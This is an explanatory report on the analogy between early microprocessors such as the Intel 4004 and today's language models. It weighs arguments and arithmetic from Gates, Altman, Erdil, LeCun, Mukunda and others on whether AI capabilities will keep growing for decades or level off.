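# The early-microprocessor analogy for AI, and the case for decades of further progress

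## What is being compared: early microprocessors and present-day AI

The early-microprocessor analogy holds that artificial intelligence is now about where the microprocessor was in the early 1970s, useful but crude, with several decades of improvement still to come. Some critics expect current AI methods to level off soon, which would make the history of chips far too optimistic a guide. Others expect AI to improve much faster than chips did. Judging these views requires some knowledge of both technologies, starting with the microprocessor.

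### From the transistor to the 8086

A transistor, invented in 1947, is an electronic switch with no moving parts. Engineers wire a few of them together to make a logic gate, a circuit that performs one elementary step, such as giving an output only when both of its inputs are on. Everything a computer does is a very large number of these steps. By the 1960s, engineers could make several transistors on a single piece of silicon, called an integrated circuit or chip (Shirriff, *The Surprising Story of the First Microprocessors*, 2016). A newer kind of transistor, the metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) type, was slower than the older kind but packed more densely and cost less to make. By the end of the decade, one MOS chip could hold a hundred or more gates.

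*Who Invented the Microprocessor?* (Laws, 2018) describes a general-purpose computer as having three parts: a central processing unit (CPU), which does the arithmetic and controls the order of operations; a store for programs and data; and circuits that connect the machine to the outside world. A microprocessor is a CPU on one chip. In the late 1960s, a CPU took up at least a whole circuit board. The CPU in the Datapoint 2200, a programmable terminal that a Texas company began developing in 1969, needed about 100 chips.

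The first microprocessor on general sale began as a calculator part. In 1969 the Japanese firm that made Busicom calculators asked Intel, then a small start-up, for 12 custom chips for a printing calculator. Intel's engineers proposed four instead, including a programmable one, the 4004. Busicom later ran into financial trouble and gave up its exclusive rights, and Intel advertised the chip to all buyers on 15 November 1971. By then, several companies had built an entire calculator on a single chip, but those chips could only calculate. The 4004 carried out instructions stored in a separate memory chip, so an engineer could give it a different job by writing a different program.

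The Intel 4004 had about 2,300 transistors (the IEEE Computer Society gives 2,250) and handled four bits at a time, enough to represent one decimal digit. Intel says the fingernail-sized chip matched the computing power of the room-sized electronic computer of 1946. Shirriff found few commercial uses beyond the calculator: a couple of pinball machines, a word processor and a vote-counting system. More powerful chips overtook it within months.

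Historians still argue over whether the Intel 4004 was the first microprocessor. Lee Boysel demonstrated working samples of a rival chip, the AL1, in April 1969, and Texas Instruments had a single-chip CPU in mid-1971 but never managed to sell it. Laws concludes that putting a CPU on a chip was "both inevitable and obvious" by then. The dispute matters little for the analogy because only a rough starting date is needed.

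Intel's next three steps appear below. The figures come from *Technical Specifications*, a table on Intel's museum site. The early uses come from Harris's lecture slides, *Processor Case Study* (2004), and *1971*, the Computer History Museum's short history of the first microprocessors.

| Chip | Introduced | Bits handled at once | Transistors | Addressable memory | Early use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
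| 4004 | November 1971 | 4 | 2,300 | 640 bytes | Busicom calculator |
| 8008 | April 1972 | 8 | 3,500 | 16 kilobytes | Terminals |
| 8080 | April 1974 | 8 | 6,000 | 64 kilobytes | Altair computer |
| 8086 | June 1978 | 16 | 29,000 | 1 megabyte | Its variant, the 8088, ran the IBM PC |

Sources disagree on the transistor counts. Shirriff gives only 3,098 for the 8008, and another Intel timeline gives 4,500 for the 8080. Performance rose much faster than the number of transistors. Intel rated the 8080 at ten times the performance of the 8008, and the 8086 at ten times that of the 8080, a hundredfold gain in about six years with roughly eight times as many transistors. Part of the difference came from clock speed, which rose about tenfold over the same years according to Intel's *Microprocessor Quick Reference Guide*. So even for chips, the rate of improvement depends on what one measures.

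### Moore's law and its arithmetic

Progress in microprocessors is usually measured by counting transistors because of an article that predates the 4004, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, made an argument about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the expense of the silicon and the package over more of them, so each one gets cheaper, but past a certain point defects spoil too many chips and the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that in 1965 the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip. He observed that this number had been doubling roughly every year and saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years, which implied 65,000 components by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he had extrapolated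 from only five data points.

Ten years later, in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that complexity had doubled about once a year, as he had forecast. But he argued that one contributor, circuit design that wasted less of the chip's surface, was nearly used up, and that by the end of the decade growth "might approximate a doubling every two years". Most people now use "Moore's law" to mean this second version. Intel's *Press Kit* on the subject describes it as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

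Over ten years, the version with annual doubling multiplies the count by 1,024, while the version with doubling every two years multiplies it by 32.

The slower rate turned out to be a remarkably good description of the next half-century. The main chip of NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card that TechPowerUp lists as released in January 2025, has 92.2 billion transistors. Starting from the 4004:

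$$\frac{92.2 \times 10^9}{2{,}300} \approx 40 \text{ million}, \qquad \log_2(40 \text{ million}) \approx 25.3 \text{ doublings}$$

Over a little more than 53 years, that is one doubling every 2.1 years. If the annual doubling of 1965 had continued from the 4004 onward, a chip of 2025 would hold about $2 \times 10^{19}$ transistors, about 200 million times as many as the real one does.

The result hardly depends on the starting figure (using 2,250 transistors adds about 0.03 of a doubling), and only a little on the choice of modern chip. NVIDIA's Blackwell processors for data centres have 208 billion transistors on two joined pieces of silicon, and counting the pair as one chip brings the average doubling time down to about 2.0 years. The RTX 5090's chip is a graphics processor, not a CPU, so the calculation compares the biggest chips engineers could build at each date rather than one product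 line. An average over 53 years also hides uneven progress. NVIDIA's previous top graphics chip had 76.3 billion transistors on 608.5 square millimetres, and the new one has 92.2 billion on 750, so transistor density fell slightly. Both chips came from the same family of manufacturing process, and the newer one has more transistors because it is larger.

### How a language model is made

AI here mostly means large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training, an automatic procedure carried out in stages, finds parameter values that work.

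Pretraining comes first. The developer collects a very large body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have raised the probability of the token that actually followed. After trillions of repetitions, the model predicts text well, which has required it to learn a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning.

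The score that pretraining drives down is the loss, the average error of these predictions. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token before seeing it. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. If it gave only one tenth, the loss would be 2.30, no better than a blind guess among ten equally likely options. Lower is better, but zero is out of reach, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as models, datasets and computing budgets grow, and they call the fitted formulas scaling laws.

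After pretraining, a model can continue a document but is much less dependable at answering a question or completing a task. Developers therefore train it further, and a large part of this training is now reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. Each attempt is scored, and training makes the successful kind more likely. This stage no longer targets next-token loss, so a model can get much better at solving problems without getting better at predicting ordinary text. The computation a trained model uses for each answer, called inference compute, can also be increased or reduced.

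Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token. Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would then take about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

This is the quantity in AI whose growth most resembles a Moore's law curve, only much steeper. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of notable models, puts the growth at 4.4 times a year since 2010. For the leading language models Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, has a rate of about 5 times a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The institute's 90% confidence interval for that rate since 2020 runs from 4 to 6. Two individual models show the scale. A language model that Johns Hopkins University published in 2010 took $5.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations. Grok 4,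 which the company xAI released in 2025 and which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$, some nine billion times as many. (Developers often keep such figures to themselves, so the true record may be higher.)

Training compute, growing 4.4-fold a year, takes about 12 years to double 25 times, while transistor counts took 53 years. The two trends aren't directly equivalent, because Moore's law gave buyers more transistors for about the same money, whereas most of the growth in training compute, according to Epoch AI, comes from developers spending more, with better hardware contributing less. Compute is also an input to a model, while the transistor count is at least a property of the finished chip. No equally simple number describes a finished AI model, which is one reason people looking at the same models disagree about how fast they are improving.

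### Three claims in one comparison

The claim that AI is at its 4004 stage can mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

People who compare AI to early microprocessors may mean that AI is as important as the microprocessor, a general component that will end up in nearly everything. This could be true even if AI stopped improving, because firms would still spend years working out what to do with the existing models.

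People who draw the analogy may instead mean that AI products are still primitive. The 4004 was first used in a desk calculator, and other people later built the personal computer with other chips. One of those chips, the 6502, was a low-cost variant of an existing design, and the Computer History Museum credits it with making possible personal computers and games from Apple, Atari and Commodore. Progress depended on putting a cheap enough chip in the right product. By the same reasoning, the chat window may be an early use of AI, as the desk calculator was for the microprocessor, and better products could arrive even if the underlying models stopped improving.

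The third possible meaning is that AI's capabilities, the range and difficulty of the tasks that models can complete, will keep growing for decades. This report examines that claim. It is the most ambitious of the three and the only one that depends on the growth in transistor counts from 2,300 to 92 billion. Readers who accept the other two claims, that AI matters and that today's products are clumsy, can easily assume that decades of growth must follow, but that does not follow from either.

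A plateau in AI progress would refute the analogy, but a slowdown by itself would not. A slowdown is a fall in the rate of improvement to a level still clearly above zero. Moore's 1975 revision described one, and nearly all the growth calculated above came after it. A plateau is a lasting fall in the rate to near zero, so a disappointing year or a delayed model would not count as one.

The S-curve is the shape that connects the two: a slow start, a period of fast growth, then a levelling off. Its simplest mathematical version is the logistic curve,

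$$f(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

where $K$ is the ceiling, $t_0$ the moment when the curve is halfway up, and $r$ the percentage growth rate at the very beginning. At any later moment the growth rate is $r(1 - f/K)$. At 1% of the ceiling, then, the curve is still growing at 99% of its original rate, and at 10% of the ceiling it is growing at 90%. Only at the halfway point has the rate dropped by half. Anyone who measures the early stretch sees what looks like steady exponential growth, and with the noise of real data can say very little about where the ceiling is.

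S-curves typically describe single techniques, though, and a field can change techniques, as chipmakers did repeatedly. If pretraining levels off, AI as a whole will plateau only if no other technique takes over.

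## The case that AI is at an early stage with decades of growth ahead

Many people in the technology industry compare AI to the microprocessor, the transistor or the early computer. They usually mean that AI is important, or that its products are still primitive. Few argue directly that its capabilities will keep growing for decades, and the most careful argument for that comes from a researcher.

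### What the best-known proponents claim

In *The Age of AI has Begun*, published in March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates ranked AI with the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone. He had challenged OpenAI to train a model that could pass a college-level biology exam without specific training on its questions, and he expected this to take two or three years. OpenAI finished in a few months, and its model answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly.

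Gates wrote that people were "only at the beginning" of what AI could do, but he expected innovation to come much faster than it had with the microprocessor. He recalled that the whole software industry of the early personal computer could nearly fit on a conference stage, whereas a large part of a global industry was now turning to AI. He thought a machine that could learn anything a person can might be a decade away or a century away. Gates therefore supports the claim that AI matters as much as the microprocessor did, but on speed he is closer to those who think AI will advance faster than chips did. He was working full-time on philanthropy by then, though Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and was building AI into its own products.

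Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared AI to the transistor instead. *Three Observations* (Altman, 2025) suggests that AI may resemble it economically, as a discovery that scales well and spreads into almost every part of the economy until people stop thinking about the companies that make it. This comparison, too, is about importance. Altman came closer to describing growth like that of chips when he wrote that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. That is a halving every 3.6 months, against the 18 months he gives for Moore's law. As evidence, he cited a roughly 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. A steady tenfold fall each year would have produced a drop of only 20 to 30 times, so the example fits his rate poorly, though the price fell faster than that rate implies.

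Altman repeated the tenfold figure in an interview quoted by the newsletter The AI Corner, this time adding that the price of a level of intelligence falls "once it's achieved". A 90% drop in the price of last year's capability will lead many more people to use it, but it won't enable any model to do anything new. Altman bases his case for new capability on a different observation, that a model's intelligence rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so each further step takes a multiple of the resources used for the last. Altman, who runs a company that depends on exponentially growing investment, saw no reason for that growth to stop "in the near future", and the latest date in his essay is 2035.

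Andrej Karpathy, who had worked at OpenAI and directed AI at Tesla, placed AI at a stage before the microprocessor. In a June 2025 talk to students, *Software Is Changing (Again)*, he compared large language models to computers of roughly the 1960s (Karpathy, 2025). Running a leading model is expensive, so companies run the models in central data centres, where many users share each machine over a network, as people once shared a mainframe. The equivalent of the personal computer hasn't arrived because it isn't yet economical. Typing to a chatbot reminded him of typing commands into a terminal before there were windows and icons.

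All of this supports the claim that AI products are primitive, and it would remain true even if the models never improved again. Karpathy also listed faults in the models themselves. They made things up, sometimes insisted that 9.11 was greater than 9.9, and couldn't build up knowledge of a workplace the way a new colleague does. He thought researchers had not really solved that last problem. These faults leave room for improvement but don't indicate how long it will take. Karpathy was working on an AI teaching start-up at the time, according to Bytepawn's *Karpathy*, a summary of the talk.

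In The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* (2026), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared AI to the microprocessor, the steam engine and electricity, and said the industry was three years into "an 80 year revolution". He was counting the 80 years from the first academic paper on neural networks in 1943, and the three years from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The phrase is therefore not a forecast of 77 more years, though it is easy to read as one. The Indie Feed's *The 80-Year Overnight Success* (2026) reports that he expressed the same idea in the phrase it uses as its title.

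Andreessen was less definite about the future. He found it hard to imagine that AI had "topped out", doubted that today's products would keep their form for five or ten years, and expected unit costs to drop sharply over the next decade. He also warned that progress would be uneven and that the industry routinely overpromises. He thought AI was at an early stage because research papers surprised him daily and AI companies' revenue was growing, both of which are evidence about the present. His firm invests in AI start-ups and is, in his words, "aggressively investing" behind every strategy it finds plausible.

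Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, comes closest to claiming that technical growth will continue. In *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time*, Suleyman (2026) wrote that this explosion was "still only just beginning". He compared systems from around 2010, when he began work on AI, with today's largest models, and wrote that training compute had grown from about $10^{14}$ operations to more than $10^{26}$, though he calls this quantity training data. That trillionfold rise is 40 doublings, or about one every five months. The size of the increase depends heavily on the starting model. From the Johns Hopkins language model of 2010 to Grok 4, it is about nine-billionfold. Both increases are enormous, but they measure an input that companies buy, and Microsoft is one of the sellers.

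### The argument in five premises

These statements have a mechanism in common, in which falling prices and rising spending feed each other. Written out in full, it makes a stronger case than any of the five men gives on his own:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, so one model can serve many unrelated uses.
2. The cost of getting a given result from it falls steeply.
3. Falling cost opens up new uses, and total spending on AI rises.
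4. Companies put much of that money into the next improvement.
5. Several independent routes to improvement remain, so when one runs out, developers can turn to another.

If all five hold for long enough, capabilities should keep growing for decades.

The first premise is the most secure. Karpathy points out that earlier neural networks had fixed functions; one might sort images into categories and do nothing else. Users can give a language model different jobs by changing its instructions, which they write in ordinary English. The Intel 4004 differed from the calculator chips of 1971 in the same way, and this may be the closest technical parallel in the comparison.

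On the second premise, the price of a token can fall while the cost of a finished task rises. Erdil (2025) observed in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, generate large numbers of tokens. If the price per token falls tenfold but a harder task takes 20 times as many tokens, the total cost doubles. Altman can still be right that any fixed level of performance quickly gets cheaper, but a claim about growing capability concerns the newest abilities, and those may stay expensive.

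Cheaper AI brings in more money only if use grows by a larger factor than price falls. Economists describe this with the elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$. If the amount used, $q$, varies with price, $p$, as $p^{-\varepsilon}$, then total spending is

$$p \cdot q \propto p^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

A tenfold price cut raises spending by 58% if the price elasticity of demand is 1.2, but lowers it by 37% if the elasticity is 0.8. Andreessen says demand for AI has grown by more than prices have fallen, and the revenue growth he describes is consistent with that. But better models also attract customers, so revenue data alone aren't enough to separate the effect of price from the effect of quality. The elasticity could also fall below 1 once the most valuable uses have been found.

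The fourth premise links money to improvement, but because of the logarithmic return that Altman describes, steady progress needs spending that multiplies, and money and electrical power may both run short. Erdil cites the internet as a warning. The combined revenue of internet companies roughly doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Its growth rate then fell about tenfold after the dotcom crash, even though people went on finding new uses for the internet for the next 25 years.

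The conclusion depends most on the fifth premise, which allows growth to continue after any single technique stops producing gains. Developers have many possible ways to make further progress, including training larger models, letting models compute for longer on each answer, finding better algorithms, and working out how a model could keep learning on the job. Andreessen adds chip design to the list. Most AI runs on graphics processors, which engineers designed for a different purpose, and he argues that anyone starting from scratch would build something more specialised and more economical.

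This list is more reassuring if its routes are independent. Suppose each of five routes has an even chance of stalling by some date. If they are independent, the chance that all five stall is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If they all rely on growing compute, the chance could be close to 50%. The second case is more likely if Erdil is right that the most important algorithmic advances take large experiments to discover and often work only in large models, because a halt in the growth of compute would then slow algorithmic progress as well.

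Even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't show that growth will last decades without an estimate of how fast the loop runs. The same loop could run so fast that AI takes over most work within ten years, which would make a comparison with fifty years of chipmaking irrelevant.

### Erdil's estimate

In April 2025, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated in its newsletter when AI would fully automate remote work, meaning jobs that people can do from home. His median estimate was about 20 years, with a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. This put him between Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything in two or three years, and the economist William Nordhaus, who thought it could take more than a century.

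Erdil's main argument starts from revenue, because no benchmark measures how much remote work AI could automate. Jobs that people can do from home account for about 46% of American wages, or $7.4 trillion a year. The worldwide figure is roughly $20 trillion, allowing for countries that have fewer such jobs. Erdil gauges the AI industry's income by the revenue of NVIDIA, the chipmaker that supplies much of the industry. Buyers spent about $100 billion on NVIDIA's processors in 2024, so revenue would have to grow about 200-fold to reach $20 trillion, which takes between seven and eight doublings. Erdil calculates that this would take seven or eight years at the recent exponential rate.

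Erdil doesn't expect that rate to last. From early 2023 to early 2025, NVIDIA's annualised revenue grew by roughly $20 billion each quarter. If that linear growth continued, full automation would be centuries away. Erdil thinks this is too pessimistic, and about eight quarters are too few to establish a trend. He settles on a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling.

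Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on that percentage. Let the first doubling take one year, and let the growth rate fall by a share $s$ after each one. Eight doublings then take

$$T = \sum_{k=0}^{7} \frac{1}{(1-s)^k} \text{ years}$$

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years for eight doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 20% | 20 |
| 30% | 38 |
| 50% (close to linear growth) | 255 |

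This is cruder than Erdil's forecast and doesn't reproduce his median. Erdil grants that the exact percentage affects the date he predicts, but maintains that any slowdown would still mean a wait of several decades. The table casts doubt on that, since a 10% fall per doubling gives a wait of only 12 years.

The $20 trillion target is also open to challenge, because it assumes that customers would pay about as much for automated work as they now pay in wages. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the price, about three fewer doublings would be enough. Erdil replies that AI won't be that cheap at first. Computers beat people by a factor of billions at arithmetic, he notes, but by only about a thousand at translation and by less than ten at the jobs done by Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. He explains the pattern with Moravec's paradox, the observation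 that the tasks evolution has made easy for humans are the hardest for machines. As AI takes on more of what people do well, its advantage in cost and speed should shrink. Revenue in early 2025 was consistent with this. The industry earned about $10,000 a year for each top-end chip's worth of computing power, close to the world's economic output per person. By Erdil's account, revenue per chip hadn't risen since ChatGPT appeared, even though the models had improved greatly.

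Erdil reaches a similar date by a second route. If AI needs at least as much computation as the brains it replaces, full automation can't happen until the total computing capacity of the world's AI systems matches that of its human brains. He puts one brain at $10^{15}$ operations per second. All of NVIDIA's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could perform about $4 \times 10^{21}$, equal to only four million brains. In 20 years, if chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, the total would be about $10^{26}$, some ten times the capacity of every human brain combined. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil reasoned similarly in 1999, when he estimated the brain at about $10^{16}$ operations per second and used Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029. The two brain estimates differ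 by a factor of ten, and neither shows how efficiently AI software would use the same amount of computation, which Erdil concedes is unclear.

The forecast fails if AI learns to do AI research and speeds up its own development without many more chips. Erdil considers this unlikely, because a researcher's job is as messy as other remote work and because extra researchers, human or automated, still need computers for their experiments. He admits these arguments "are not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress will run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles.

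Erdil's view thus supports the case for decades of growth, but he expects AI to eventually change the economy more than chips have so far. He expects economic growth to become explosive once AI has automated much of the economy.

### Spread of use and growth of capability

Full automation of remote work requires models that can do the jobs and employers who hand the jobs over, and the second can take much longer than the first. Even if AI takes decades to spread through the economy, it doesn't follow that AI will keep improving for decades, though it may. People often make this inference because they confuse adoption with capability.

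Electric power is the standard counterexample. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) emphasise in *AI as Normal Technology* that inventors had built electric motors by the 1880s, yet factories saw the gains in productivity only in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Most of those forty years went into rebuilding factories. Even if motors had never improved after 1890, owners would still have had decades of rebuilding to do, so the length of the delay doesn't show how much motors improved.

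In "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI by separating three processes. Researchers invent methods, such as the language model. Companies turn methods into products, such as a code editor with a model built in. People and organisations then adopt the products and change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each process has its own timescale, and that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption trails technical ability by decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't mean that AI's effects will be minor. They expect transformative effects on the economy and society to take decades, even if AI methods advance quickly.

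AI reaches people faster than electricity did. Andreessen remarks that nobody could download electricity or indoor plumbing, and Karpathy says that ChatGPT arrived on the computers of billions of people almost overnight, with consumers, unusually, ahead of governments and corporations. But in slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cites figures in which 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The corresponding gain in labour productivity is 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, or a 25% improvement in the hours that involve AI. Office workers could use AI for many times more hours with the models they already have.

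Slow adoption is not evidence of slow technical progress. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The reply is right about this, because a technology could spread through the economy at the same modest pace in its early years whether it was about to plateau, had decades of growth ahead, or was about to accelerate.

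Narayanan suggests the one plausible argument that slow adoption leads to slow, prolonged growth in capability. He writes in his slides that "adoption puts a speed limit on innovation". He argues that developers have already used what AI could learn from the internet, so it must now learn by doing. Wider use reveals failures and supplies experience, developers use both to improve the product, and more people then use the better product. Self-driving cars took decades to develop in this way. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress over a few decades towards AI that can do much of what humans do.

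This argument relies on the unstated assumption that AI is limited mostly by a lack of experience from real use. Where a computer can check the result, reinforcement learning lets a model practise millions of times without any customers. The assumption is more plausible for work such as driving or medicine, where errors can do serious harm and feedback is slow. But if lack of use is the main limit, the instant distribution that Karpathy and Andreessen describe should shorten the wait, because developers can learn from a very large number of users at once.

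## The case that progress with present methods will level off

The loop of falling prices and rising investment stops if more money no longer buys better models. Several groups of critics expect this to happen with language models, each for a different reason. Most of them think AI research will then continue with other methods.

### A missing ingredient

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, regards language models as useful products but a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He set out his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* in June 2022. He argues that an intelligent system needs to plan using a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the results of its possible actions. A language model predicts the next token, and LeCun doubts that more parameters or more text will ever enable it to plan.

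LeCun also compares the amount of data a child sees with the amount of text used to train a large language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. In early 2024 he estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, which adds up to about $10^{15}$ bytes over that time, roughly 50 times as much as the training text. In later talks he cut the optic nerve figure to a tenth and assumed a larger text collection, which made the two amounts about equal. Either way, he thinks text leaves out most of what a child learns by looking. He answers the objection that much of what the eye takes in is repetitive by arguing that a system learns the structure of the world from that repetition.

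Another of his arguments is about errors. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course, and that the model can never get back. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$P = (1 - e)^n$$

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong and never corrects its mistakes, an answer of 1,000 tokens comes out right 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens almost never. But reasoning models often notice a mistake, return to an earlier step and try again, so a longer answer can be more accurate than a short one.

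LeCun has also made a concrete prediction that failed. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he said that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. This suggests that text contains more about the physical world than he assumed, though his defenders can fairly say that describing a moving table is easier than controlling a robot that moves one.

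If LeCun is right, language models will stay weak at physical tasks and unfamiliar long-range planning, and systems of another design will overtake them. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, a company that builds world models, so he now has a financial as well as a reputational stake in being right.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, thinks AI needs a different ingredient, explicit symbols and rules. He wants to combine these with neural networks, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. Since *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he has argued that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples but can't be trusted to apply an abstract rule to cases that don't. He traces the false statements that language models present as fact to this weakness. On his account, more data widens the range of familiar cases but leaves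 failures outside that range just as hard to foresee. He therefore predicts that models built with present methods will remain unreliable, even if their best performance improves a good deal.

### Slow feedback

AI's most impressive recent results come from a few fields, including coding, mathematics and weather forecasting. In a Bloomberg column carried by News India Times, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, attributes this to the fields' plentiful training data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers. Constant correction stops small errors from building up. He cites OpenAI's announcement that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, only three years after the company was describing its models as good at grade-school maths. But he doesn't expect the same in cancer research, where experiments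 on living systems take years to give a result.

His historical example is the atomic bomb. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while 80% went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium. More physicists would not have produced the material sooner.

Mukunda also mentions Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering that makes this argument exact. If a share $p$ of a process runs $k$ times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

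$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/k}$$

A treatment might need three years of thinking and seven years of trials. Even if AI did all the thinking instantly, the total would fall only from ten years to seven, a speed-up of 1.43 times.

The time trials take limits how soon each treatment arrives, but not how many arrive. If AI picked better candidates, so that one trial in two succeeded instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would yield five times as many treatments, though each would still spend seven years in testing. Mukunda grants that intelligence might improve the "hit rate" but gives this little weight, even though it could matter a great deal in a field where most candidates fail.

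He also argues that people use intelligence first where feedback is best, so it is worth less on the problems that remain, and its power is unlikely to keep growing. One of his own examples is evidence against this. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The industry hired those researchers and density kept doubling, so rising difficulty doesn't cause a plateau if effort rises with it.

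Current evidence on the feedback argument is mixed. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, described in IBM's *AI’s advance is steady, not sudden, study finds*, drew on more than 17,000 evaluations of AI on text-based tasks from across the American labour market. The researchers found improvement across many tasks at once, and estimated that models already do acceptable work on half to three-quarters of them without human edits. This counts against the idea that AI advances only in code and mathematics. But "acceptable" meant minimally sufficient, and text-based tasks don't include anything like a seven-year trial.

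Evidence from inside the AI companies fits Mukunda's argument better. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks because a computer must be able to mark them. Using data that OpenAI and Google have released on their own use of AI, he finds that models manage far shorter tasks in messy real work than the benchmarks imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts projected.

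Unlike LeCun's objection, this one applies to AI of any design. A system with a perfect world model of the laboratory would still have to wait for results from patients, unless its model was good enough to make the trial unnecessary. If the argument is right, progress will be steep in some fields and slow in others, rather than leveling off everywhere.

### The S-curve

People often say that every technology follows an S-curve and that AI will too, but they usually don't estimate where the curve flattens. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) makes an estimate by plotting models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, against their training compute. It takes a score of 90% as a rough stand-in for human-level AI. The fitted curve reaches 90% at about $10^{25}$ operations and flattens near 95%. Its slope at $10^{25}$ operations is about 12 percentage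 points per tenfold increase in compute, falling to about 3 at $10^{26}$ and less than 1 beyond $10^{27}$.

The estimate is weak. Shukla anchors his curve to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, but two points can't determine a logistic curve, which has three unknowns. He also borrows an exponent of 0.34 from a 2022 scaling law by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues and applies it to compute, though in their formula it applies to the number of parameters. His results are also inconsistent. If returns fall by a factor of 3.6 with each tenfold increase, as he calculates, the gains after 90% would total about 9 points, taking the curve to 99%.

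A better fit wouldn't fix the argument, because no model can score more than 100% on an exam. Scores on any such test will flatten near the top even if the ability behind them keeps growing at a constant rate. A pupil who gets 98% on an arithmetic exam has little room to improve on that exam but still has much more mathematics to learn.

Shukla defends the S-curve argument, but he forecasts only that larger models will bring smaller gains. "Constraints don't end progress," he writes. "They redirect it." He thinks scaling alone won't lead to human-level AI, and that developers will turn to more efficient designs, better training after the pretraining stage and more inference compute.

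### The AI100 report

A more authoritative warning about scaling comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), run by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Every five years, a panel of experts assesses the field for the study. A panel of 12 led by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford wrote the third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, which came out on 10 November 2026.

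The AI100 study panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reports the panel's finding that scaling is now running into constraints on data and compute, which are shifting the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel's reasons are that new high-quality data is scarce and compute for the leading models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

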